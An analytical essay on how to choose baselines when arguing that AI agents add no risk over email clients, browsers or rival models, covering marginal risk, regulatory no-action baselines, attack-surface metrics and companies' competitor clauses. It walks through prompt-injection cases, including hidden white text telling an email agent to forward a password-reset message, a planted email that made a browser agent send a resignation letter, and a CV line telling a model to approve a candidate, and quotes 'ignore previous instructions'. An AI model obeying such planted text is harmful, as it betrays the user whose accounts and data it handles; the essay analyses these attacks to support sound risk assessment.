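# Choosing baselines when judging whether an AI agent adds risk over existing software

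## What an AI agent is, and how the comparison argument runs

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. An agent can send an email, book a flight or change a file, whereas a chatbot writes text for a person to read. Companies now sell agents for ordinary chores, and people who defend them against safety worries often argue that an agent can do nothing that an email program, a browser extension, an automation script or a human assistant could not already do, so it adds no risk worth separate treatment. This is the comparison argument, and the existing software or person the agent is compared with is the baseline. Whether the argument works in a given case depends on four premises, which are easier to judge after seeing what an agent does step by step.

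In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". A system has discretion if it can choose among permitted actions when its instructions do not specify which to take. A mail rule that files every message from the bank in one folder acts on the mailbox but has no discretion, so it is not an agent. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges in its reply to NIST that "agent" has no settled definition, but it describes a similar common feature, which is that agents determine what actions to take and then take them.

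The model takes in text and produces more text, and it cannot access a mailbox on its own. The scaffolding software supplies the tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "send this message". It gives the model the user's instruction and a description of the tools. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop continues until the output contains no tool request.

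Permissions limit what the tools can reach. They define what a program or person is technically allowed to read, change or send. On Google's list of Gmail permissions, for example, one lets a program send mail on the user's behalf, and another lets it only view messages and settings.

### One message, two programs

One example is an agent that reads, sorts, answers and deletes one person's email. *Agentic Email* (2026), on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes people who already let a model read all their mail, decide what to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others by itself. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* describes a commercial version, in which Claude sends, answers and forwards Gmail messages. By default, it asks before sending, but the user can turn that off.

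Suppose the owner of the mailbox has turned it off and has told her agent to deal with the routine mail and clear out what she doesn't need. A message arrives from her dentist's office asking her to come on Friday at ten instead of Thursday. The scaffolding software fetches the message and adds its text to the model's input, after the owner's instruction. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox for anything about Friday, and the search turns up a train ticket for noon. The model then outputs a reply accepting ten o'clock, and after that a request to delete the dentist's message. The owner never said whether dental appointments were routine or whether two hours was enough to catch a train, so the model's output settled both questions.

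An ordinary email client fetches the same message and shows it, then does nothing more until she clicks. She may forget the train or delete the message by accident, but the client will not make either mistake on its own.

The two programs can hold exactly the same permissions. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts any use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the standard protocols email clients use to fetch and send mail, under the broadest Gmail permission, which covers reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all mail. Claude has less access than that, since according to Engadget it can archive messages or move them to the trash but cannot permanently delete them. On permissions alone, the agent looks safer.

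Someone could add a line to the message under the dentist's signature, in white letters on a white background, asking the assistant to forward the owner's latest password-reset email to an outside address and then delete it. The programmer Simon Willison uses a similar example, which *Agentic Email* repeats. In the client, the line would remain unseen and do nothing. In the agent, the line would enter the model's input with the rest of the message, and the model may then output a request to forward the email. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text planted in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user.

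OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found by an automated attacker that OpenAI built to look for weaknesses in its own browser agent. The attacker placed an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI then trained a more resistant model on attacks of this kind. The demonstration shows that such an attack could work on a product already on the market, but it doesn't measure how often one would.

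The weakness is hard to remove because of how the models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack on databases. A database engine distinguishes commands from data, so programmers can ensure it never runs data as a command. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts what text comes next. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness, and recommends limiting what an attacker could gain. One rule he favors is that a model reading a stranger's text should have only that stranger's privileges. An email agent following this rule would lose its powerful tools whenever it read a stranger's email, which is a good part of its job.

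### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a system, with no comparison made. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, uses a similar definition, the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. To calculate absolute risk for the email agent, one would list what could go wrong in a year, multiply the probability of each harm by its cost, and add the results. With invented numbers, if the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak costing $20,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of a botched reply costing $50, its absolute risk is $25 a year.

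Marginal risk is the risk with the agent minus the risk under the baseline. If the same owner, working by hand in her email client, would lose an average of $22 a year to phishing and her own mistakes, the agent's marginal risk is $25 - $22 = $3 a year. Marginal risk can also be negative.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks for the increase in risk to be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, the owner of one mailbox can ignore a rise from $22 to $25, which is about 14%, but the same percentage rise in a bank's $22 million of yearly fraud losses is $3 million.

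### Why people argue from a comparison

The figures above are invented because real ones are hard to get. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that absolute risk is difficult to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, writes in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that nuclear engineers can often work from the historical failure rates of components, while risk estimates for the most advanced AI are mostly qualitative. Both works are about extreme harms. Leaked and wrongly deleted emails are more common and somebody could count them, but a new product has a short record and its maker keeps changing the model inside it.

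A comparison avoids some of these problems because an unknown that affects both sides equally cancels out. A program that leaks half as many tax returns is better, however much harm each leak does. A comparison can also work where there is no right answer to check against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares an AI paired with a human against two humans at scoring bids for contracts. Over 200 synthetic cases, the pair with the AI had a 0.2% lower rate of inconsistent decisions. The paper describes this as no worse and slightly better. If each case counts once, the difference is less than half a case, so "slightly better" overstates the result.

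If the owner refuses the agent, she still faces some risk, because she goes on reading her own mail and can still click on a fake invoice or send the salary list to the wrong Peter. Anthropic tells NIST that the consequences of error are serious "in both directions", since too little security leads to serious harm and too much prescription slows a useful technology. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in warning against too much prescription, but refusing an agent leaves some risk in place regardless of who makes that point.

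Other fields use the same reasoning. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The reasoning also appears in the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and available capabilities, but says that a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm could follow later.

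### The four premises

An example close to the full argument comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity's position, as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, is that user agents are "agents of the user". *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the internet security blog Educated Guesswork, grants that an attacker could use prompt injection to buy things in a customer's name, but judges this "not any worse" than what an attacker could do with a serious flaw in an ordinary browser. The post also calls misbehaviour by the model a new category of threat, so it does not claim that agents add no risk.

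Written out for the email agent, with the email client as the baseline, the whole argument goes like this:

1. Acceptance premise: people already accept the risk of the email client, and rightly so.
2. Equal-access premise: the agent has no more permissions than the client.
3. Access-fixes-risk premise: equal permissions mean equal risk.
4. Substitution premise: the agent replaces the client, and the owner uses it about as much.

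Therefore the agent adds no risk worth separate treatment.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that the agent is no riskier than the client each time she uses it, premise 4 extends this to the total risk, and premise 1 implies that the total is acceptable. If any premise is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

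The acceptance premise is false if people tolerate the baseline's risk only because they don't know about it, or if they accept it on conditions the agent cannot meet. For example, people live with browser flaws partly because browser makers keep fixing them. If David C is right that prompt injection may have no complete fix, then accepting the risk of browser flaws does not imply accepting the risk of prompt injection. Whether the premise holds also depends on the choice of baseline, especially on whether it already includes other AI systems. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers often leave this unclear.

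Equal access is the easiest premise to check, since it only requires comparing two lists of permissions. Many agents will fail this check. The email agents in *Agentic Email* can also connect to a calendar and arrange or refuse meetings, which a plain email client cannot. Permission lists don't show where the data is processed, however. Educated Guesswork notes that in most agentic browsers the model runs on its provider's servers, so most of what the agent sees is sent there. An email agent built that way sends the owner's mail to one more company, even if its permissions are identical to the client's.

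As for the claim that access fixes risk, it helps to write the risk as a sum:

R = Σ p(a) × h(a)

Here a runs over every action the permissions allow, p(a) is the expected number of times a year that the action happens harmfully, and h(a) is the harm each time. Permissions determine which actions are in the sum. They set the same limit on the worst single action in both programs, which gives an engineer who plans for the worst case a valid reason to treat the two alike. But permissions don't determine p(a). Either program can send a tax return to a stranger if the owner makes a mistake or is tricked, but the agent can also send it if the model makes a mistake or is tricked.

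An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and everything from one particular sender. The user means only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either, without exceeding its permissions. This is a judgement failure, meaning harm from the agent's own choice. According to Fortune (2026), an agent called OpenClaw differs from a normal app because it decides by itself when to use its add-ons and how to chain them together, so a small mistake in its permissions can grow into a serious one.

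Attackers' costs matter as well. Educated Guesswork observes that a working browser exploit is valuable and probably not worth using to steal an iPad. If prompt injection were easy and cheap, attackers might well use it for thefts that small. Attacks would then be much more frequent, though the worst case would be the same.

None of this shows that the agent's p(a) is larger overall. An agent might ignore a fake bank notice that its tired owner would have clicked on. The premise is false if the frequencies differ in either direction, and a list of permissions is not enough to tell which is higher.

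Substitution fails if the owner uses the agent in addition to the client. She probably keeps the client on her phone, where she can still fall for phishing, and OpenAI describes prompt injection as a threat beyond the traditional ones of user error and software flaws. Substitution also fails if the agent does more than she did. If she used to answer 30 messages a day and the agent answers 200, with the same risk per message, the total risk is more than six times as large. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that accident risks, such as bad health advice from a chatbot, are likely to grow with the number of users.

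The phrase "separate treatment" in the conclusion can mean anything from an extra page in a security manual to a new law. Most respondents to NIST's request for information wanted something modest. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position was to add agent-specific parts to existing security frameworks rather than build a new regime. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents also widely agreed that agents present novel threats. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NIST asked specifically about novel risks and heard from people who chose to respond. A new kind of threat can also add very little to the total risk.

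## What counts as a baseline

People who compare the email agent with an email client can mean any of four things by the baseline: how the owner's mailbox fared before she had an agent, how it would fare from now on if she turned the agent down, how it would fare with the best other product she could get, or how much loss anyone should have to accept. An ordinary email client can stand for all four, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing, and the verdict on the agent can change each time.

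Some invented figures illustrate this. As before, the agent costs the owner an average of $25 a year, and handling her mail by hand used to cost her $22. Scammers have since started sending more convincing invoices, so handling it by hand would cost her $28 in the coming year. A more cautious version of the agent, which sorts and drafts but asks her before sending or deleting anything, would reduce the loss to $15. Her employer, who pays for the losses, will accept up to $30 per mailbox.

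| Baseline | Question | Loss per year | The agent, at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How things were before | Have things got worse? | $22 | $3 worse |
| What would happen without the agent | What does adopting it change? | $28 | $3 better |
| Best available alternative | Could she do better? | $15 | $10 worse |
| What would be acceptable | Is it tolerable at all? | $30 | $5 inside the limit |

A salesman for the agent would quote the $28 and a critic would quote the $15, and both would be telling the truth.

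Past losses are the easiest baseline to get, but comparing against them attributes to the agent changes in losses that were due to scammers' behavior. For someone deciding whether to adopt the agent, a better baseline is the losses she would have had in the same year without it, since that isolates the effect of her decision. If she adopts the agent, those losses can't be observed and have to be estimated.

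The "best" alternative has to be judged on more than risk, or the best alternative to any email program would be to have no email. If approving messages takes the owner ten minutes a week, the cautious version takes up almost nine hours of her time a year and saves $10, a trade many people would reasonably refuse.

A limit differs from the other baselines because both the agent and the client can fail it. If the employer would bear only $20, both the agent and the owner working by hand would fail. Somebody also has to choose the limit and justify it.

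The comparison argument requires the email client to be two of these things at once: what the owner would otherwise use (the substitution premise) and something whose risk is tolerable (the acceptance premise). Both premises hold with the figures above. But the $15 version is still a problem for the acceptance premise, because it is hard to maintain that people *rightly* accept a loss of $28 if they could cheaply avoid almost half of it.

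### Forecasts in regulation and environmental law

US government agencies face the same choice when they estimate the costs and benefits of a major new rule. Their instructions are in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, a guidance document from the White House budget office. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023, but the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required the budget director to reinstate it, and a memorandum of February 12, 2025 did so. The White House list of such memoranda shows no further change up to late June 2026.

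The reversal matters little for baselines. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found that both the 2003 text and the draft of its replacement recommend a no-action baseline, which is a forecast of the world without the rule. If factories are already replacing their old boilers, the agency can't credit a new boiler rule with cleaner air that would have come anyway. In the mailbox example, the no-action figure is $28, although $22 is the amount supported by a record.

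Agencies often describe baselines badly. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored the baselines in 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5, based on whether the agency had described the likely future without federal intervention. The average was 2.4. Fifteen rules scored 1, which suggests that the agency asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence, and four scored 0. These agencies had written instructions to follow, while someone who says an AI agent is no worse than an email client usually has none and rarely gives a forecast.

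The circular also allows a different baseline where Congress has already settled part of the matter. If a law requires factories to install filters and the agency can choose only the deadline, the agency may take the filters as given and count only the effects of the deadline. Similarly, an employer might require all staff to use a particular email agent but let them choose the settings. For an employee choosing settings, the right baseline already includes the agent. The employer can't use that baseline to defend the requirement, because the agent's risk would not count as added risk.

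Environmental law has a similar requirement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency planning a project with significant effects must study alternatives, including taking no action. The White House Council on Environmental Quality has rescinded its regulations detailing this requirement, and ESA's *Permitting Policy Tracker* describes the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to remove references to them from its own procedures, but Congress wrote the no-action alternative into the act itself in 2023.

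The council's 1981 guidance has an example that applies well to software. If the government refuses permission for a railway to a facility, and the refusal would predictably lead to a new road and more trucks, the trucks belong in the no-action alternative. Similarly, an employer who bans email agents should expect some staff to paste confidential messages into a free chatbot on their phones. The leaks from that practice belong in the baseline, and including them makes the agent look better by comparison. Because a seller could make any product look safe by assuming a reckless enough substitute, somebody would have to check that the staff really would do this.

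### Real alternatives and ideals

The classic case for comparing real options with each other comes from economics. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz accused the economist Kenneth Arrow of a "nirvana approach", as Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* recounts. He meant comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one and concluding that the existing one should be replaced because it falls short. Demsetz wanted economists to compare arrangements that could actually exist. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes the three fallacies he thought the approach was prone to: the grass is always greener, the free lunch, and "people could be different".

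A critic of an email agent can easily commit all of these fallacies. He notices that the agent misreads one message in a thousand and tells the owner to go back to reading her own mail, without asking how many she misreads (the grass is greener). Or he tells her to approve every message and forgets the nine hours this takes (the free lunch). The last fallacy matters most here, because the $15 figure for the cautious version might depend on it. That figure is based on the owner reading each draft before she approves it. If she is clicking "yes" without looking by the two-hundredth draft, her real loss will be closer to the loss from the agent that never asks. The estimate should therefore be based on how owners actually behave.

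Defenders of agents can also make the mistake of comparing an ideal with a reality, as when they compare an agent's performance in its maker's demonstration with that of a tired person at work.

I don't think Demsetz's argument rules out limits. A limit that no available product meets may look like an unattainable ideal, but people can often do without the product, as when engineers close an unsafe bridge. The mailbox owner can hardly give up email, but she can avoid keeping her tax returns in her mailbox.

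### Whether anyone accepted the old risk

The email client can only serve as a standard for acceptable risk if people have accepted its risk in some meaningful sense. Continued use is fairly weak evidence of this, since people might keep using it out of habit, ignorance or lack of choice.

Organisations, like individuals, can trust a process out of habit. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the right answers. They note that this problem is common with long-standing systems "deemed safe by convention". If a company has scored contract bids the same way for twenty years and never checked the scores, its confidence in the method is little evidence of how good the method is.

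The owner of the mailbox is in a similar position. She has never added up how much harm phishing does her, and if she overlooks an important message she may never find out. Even if she knew, she couldn't do much about it, because her bank, her dentist and her employer all write to her by email. A better test would be whether she would accept the risk if she knew its size and had a decent alternative. This test still leaves out other people whose information is in her mailbox, such as a colleague whose salary it mentions or a friend who sent medical news. Nobody asked them about either program.

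Still, long toleration of a risk is some reason to treat it as acceptable. People have heard about spam and scams for decades, and email providers have built filters against them. Anyone who dismisses this as habit has to set an acceptable level of risk some other way and defend that choice too.

If the acceptance premise fails, the owner might have a stronger reason to switch, because her old arrangement was worse than she thought. But the seller can no longer recommend the agent on the grounds that it is no worse than email.

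### How "marginal risk" came into AI policy

In AI policy, discussion of marginal risk grew out of the debate over open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief that recommended judging open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this advice into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. One of their examples was the worry that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The same information was also on the internet, so people could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether they used the internet as a baseline.

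Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, establishes how large the risk is without the model, lists the defences that already exist, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could cope with it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Take the hidden line of white text that tells the email agent to forward a password-reset message:

1. The threat is a stranger who wants to get into the owner's accounts and can do no more than send her an email.
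2. Without the agent, he could send her a fake login page and hope she types in her password.
3. Spam filters and her own suspicion already offer some protection against the fake page.
4. The evidence to look for is how often the hidden line works on the agent, compared with how often the fake page works on her.
5. The agent's maker could require her approval before it forwards anything that contains a password link.
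6. The maker may change the model next month, so the measurements could soon be out of date.

A comparison of permissions misses the third step. Her suspicion protects her from the fake page but not from a line she never sees.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies did not show an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong. In one of two cases they worked through themselves, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, partly because attackers already had good tools for such searches. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and AI systems have since become far better at finding flaws.

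"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that open models add considerable marginal risk when it comes to fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce such images, but people could tune an open model to depict a particular person, and then somebody with no skill could use it. This led to much more harm even though the old tool could do the same thing, so showing that a new tool has no new capabilities is not enough to show that it adds no risk.

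The paper acknowledges that its method covers only known risks and cannot weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk. The method also addresses only deliberate misuse. Its first step is to name an attacker, and there is none when an agent deletes the wrong month of email, so anyone applying the method to agents has to extend it to cover judgement failures.

Many people now accept in principle that AI models should be compared against a baseline, but fewer make the comparison. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

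### A baseline that moves

Once several email agents are on the market, a company with a new one can compare it with either the plain email client or the riskiest agent already on sale. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen call the first a pre-AI baseline and the second a post-AI baseline. The term "pre-AI" is a bit loose, since their example is a world with only the technology of 2023, when chatbots were already widely used. The important difference is that only the post-AI baseline changes with every release.

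Suppose the first agent costs its owner $25 a year, as above, and a rival then releases another that costs the same. The new agent's marginal risk is zero compared with the first agent, but $3 a year compared with the owner's record of $22 a year with the client. If the rival reports only "no marginal risk", readers can't tell which baseline the rival used.

The difference grows with repetition. Say a regulator lets each new release add up to 10% to the risk of the last one, and companies use the whole allowance. After *n* releases the risk is

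R(n) = R(0) × 1.1ⁿ

and since 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.59, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6. The $25 agent has become a $65 agent, and every release passed. Now suppose the regulator instead forbids anything more than 25% above the original, which is $31.25. The first release brings the loss to $27.50 and the second to $30.25. The third would bring it to about $33.28, so the regulator stops it.

A company can also get around a moving limit by taking smaller steps. A single release that raised the risk by 61% would fail the 10% test, but the company could reach the same level in five releases of 10% each. Competition speeds this up. If two companies take turns, each going 10% above the other's latest product, the risk reaches about 2.6 times its original level after five releases each.

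These sums show how much added risk such a rule permits, but real releases may add less. An update can also lower the risk, as OpenAI's retraining of its browser agent did. When products get safer, a moving baseline can tighten the standard, which is one reason to compare new trains or medical devices with existing ones. But if a rule allows small increases and never adds them up, Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

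### Competitors as the baseline

Some AI companies' safety policies include competitors' models as a post-AI baseline. In their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of these (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this baseline openly or by implication.

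Anthropic's policy at the time, the most plainly worded, was that it might lower its own protections if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Its first policy, in 2023, was much stricter and allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to meet more conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a system with dangerous capabilities and without equivalent protections, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

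Google DeepMind allowed itself to relax security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon considered how much a model adds to tools people already have, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models among those tools. Meta's test was whether a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this oddly means that if two models could each help a terrorist equally well, neither meets the test, because neither is necessary. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies it.

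Anthropic and OpenAI's justification has some merit. Safeguards take time and money, and adding them may not make the world much safer if an equally capable model is freely available without them. But a company that relies on this argument has to establish three facts, and Williams and colleagues think each is hard to verify.

A company that uses a competitor's model as a baseline has to know that the model is as capable as the comparison assumes. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases, which can be exaggerated.

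The company also has to know that the competitor's protections are weaker. This is hard to establish because rivals keep some of their measures secret, and other measures have no visible effect on how a model behaves. A company that thinks highly of its own safeguards and poorly of everyone else's could easily get this wrong, and it would save money by doing so.

Finally, it has to show that relaxing its protections would leave total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, this requires that criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two doubtful and the third unlikely. The claim is even weaker for accidents, which increase with use.

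They add that even perfect verification wouldn't prevent a race to the bottom, since the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and it moves the discussion of competitors to an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix is still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to make commitments that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

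### Other people's recklessness

There is also a moral objection to this kind of baseline, which is that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that a second laboratory is just as careless doesn't make it all right for its director to carry on.

A correct calculation of marginal risk supports the objection here. If the two chances are independent, her laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%, almost as much as it would add if it were the only laboratory. Williams and colleagues mention that biologists sometimes argue from what other laboratories are doing, for example when several already work with the same virus, but those biologists work under strict outside oversight.

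The calculation and the objection lead to different conclusions when the risks are very large. Suppose three companies each have an 80% chance of building a machine that could kill everyone, and the first such machine has a 90% chance of doing so. With one company, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. With two it is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%. Each of the three can therefore truthfully say that its own participation adds less than three percentage points, so each looks less responsible as the overall danger grows. Their three contributions add up to less than nine points, which leaves about eighty points that no company accounts for.

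Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a miner who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to make him ill. Each mine owner can argue that the man would have fallen ill even without exposure at that owner's mine, yet some jurisdictions hold all of them liable.

One reply to the objection is that people at AI companies build powerful systems because they believe they are improving the odds of a good outcome, not because they think they are adding a harmless amount to somebody else's risk. That may be true of many of them, but it is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence. It doesn't justify a written policy that lets a company relax its protections because a rival has none.

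Another reply is that the companies could all stop together. If the danger is as great as 72% for a single company, even a selfish company should want nobody to build the machine, itself included. It would gladly stop if it could be sure that the others would too, so its problem is mostly trust. A marginal calculation leaves out this possibility because it takes the others' behaviour as fixed.

If a browser extension already leaks a user's address book to advertisers, an email agent that leaks the same addresses to the same advertisers adds no risk over that baseline. But the extension's maker could make the same argument by treating the agent as the baseline, and the user has to remove both to keep her addresses private.

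## Attack surface: what it counts and what it leaves out

Security engineers can compare two programs by their attack surfaces, without estimating how often anything goes wrong. A program's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can put data in or take data out. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, found that professionals use the term to mean different things. Still, a measured attack surface is the closest thing to a numerical version of the premise that access determines risk. If the email agent and the email client have about the same attack surface, someone defending the agent can argue that it is no easier to attack than the client.

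### Where the measure comes from

In 2003 Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, listed 17 features of Windows that give an attacker an opening, such as open network connections and an active guest account. He gave each feature a weight and added up the weights for seven versions of the system. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three features and turned the list into a general method. They count a background service as 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and another 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's powers. The method doesn't rely on a count of known bugs, which would miss those nobody has found yet, and it doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is.

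The scores agreed with some real-world experience. Following Microsoft's security checklist lowered the score of Windows NT 4.0 with its web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and machines locked down this way escaped the Code Red worm of 2001. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only a few configurations of one product.

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, replaced the Windows checklist with a formula that suits other software too:

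A = ( Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) )

The first sum runs over methods m (the pieces of code that take data in from outside or send it out), the second over channels c (such as network connections), and the third over data items i (such as files that the program uses and an outsider may be able to alter). In each case d is the damage potential and e is the effort an attacker needs. For a method, d depends on the privileges the code runs with, and e depends on the access rights an attacker needs to use it. An opening therefore scores high if an attacker could do a lot of damage through it with little effort.

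Manadhata and Wing keep the three resulting numbers separate. Howard and colleagues had already warned against reading much into a single total, because it adds quantities with different units. A system with many open connections and no guest accounts could get the same total as one with no open connections and many guest accounts, although an attacker would attack them quite differently.

Both measures are for comparing similar software. Howard and colleagues assume that the two systems face the same attackers in the same environment, and they suggest treating them as two versions of one system. They say that using their score to rank Windows against Linux would be "a big mistake" because the threats would differ even if the lists of features were identical. Manadhata and Wing also allow comparisons between different programs that do the same job, such as two mail servers.

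An email client and an email agent don't face the same attackers, even though they work on the same mailbox, because prompt injection works only on the agent.

### A score for each email program

This simplified score uses invented numbers. Damage runs from 1 to 4. Effort is 1 if any stranger can use the opening and 4 if they must first log in as the owner. Both programs can read, send and delete all the owner's mail.

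| Opening | Damage ÷ effort | Client | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: receive a message | 4 ÷ 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Method: send a message | 4 ÷ 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Method: delete a message | 4 ÷ 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **All methods** | | **6** | **6** |
| Channel: link to the mail server | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Channel: link to the model's provider | 2 ÷ 4 | none | 0.5 |
| **All channels** | | **2** | **2.5** |
| Data: stored messages | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 | 3 |
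| Data: settings file | 4 ÷ 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **All data items** | | **4** | **4** |

The client scores (6, 2, 4) and the agent scores (6, 2.5, 4). They differ only because the agent also connects to the company that runs the model. If the agent, like Claude, could not permanently delete messages, its damage figure for deletion might drop from 4 to 2, which would lower its methods total from 6 to 5.5.

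The mistake is in the effort figures for sending and deleting. A stranger needs the owner's password or her computer to make the client send something, so a 4 is reasonable. With the agent, he can email her and ask the model to send it. The score doesn't change because it derives effort from access rights, and he still has none to her mailbox.

### When text works as a command

Ordinary email clients can sometimes treat a message as a command too. Howard and colleagues describe a flaw from February 2002 in the component that displayed HTML messages in Outlook Express, Microsoft's email program at the time. If a message contained an embedded object longer than 512 bytes, code hidden in that object could run on the victim's computer when she merely previewed the message.

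The important difference is in how the flaws are repaired. The display component's programmers had left out a length check, and Microsoft could issue a patch. Programmers could also fix the flaws that allowed SQL injection, the database attack David C compares with prompt injection. He recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting them, and are now rare because programmers adopted better methods.

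Nobody has an equivalent check for language models. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. A programmer can make the attack harder by marking the CV as outside material. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" works less well, since there are endless ways to reword them. In October 2026, Boero reported from a French security conference that even the best models could not yet fend off such attacks (*Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*).

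Partial protection is worth less against an attacker than against an accident, because an attacker can try again. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security. Suppose a filter stops 95% of planted instructions and an attacker sends fifty differently worded emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Sending fifty strange emails may also expose the attacker, so David C recommends logging failed tool requests.

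### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew long before language models that an outsider can use a program's permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the place for his notes, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

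The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right to carry out his request. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its maker, and no way to keep them apart. An analyst who scored the file by the customer's access rights would have entered a high effort value for it, as the table does for sending mail.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for his own output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because he didn't have one. The compiler would use its own token only for statistics.

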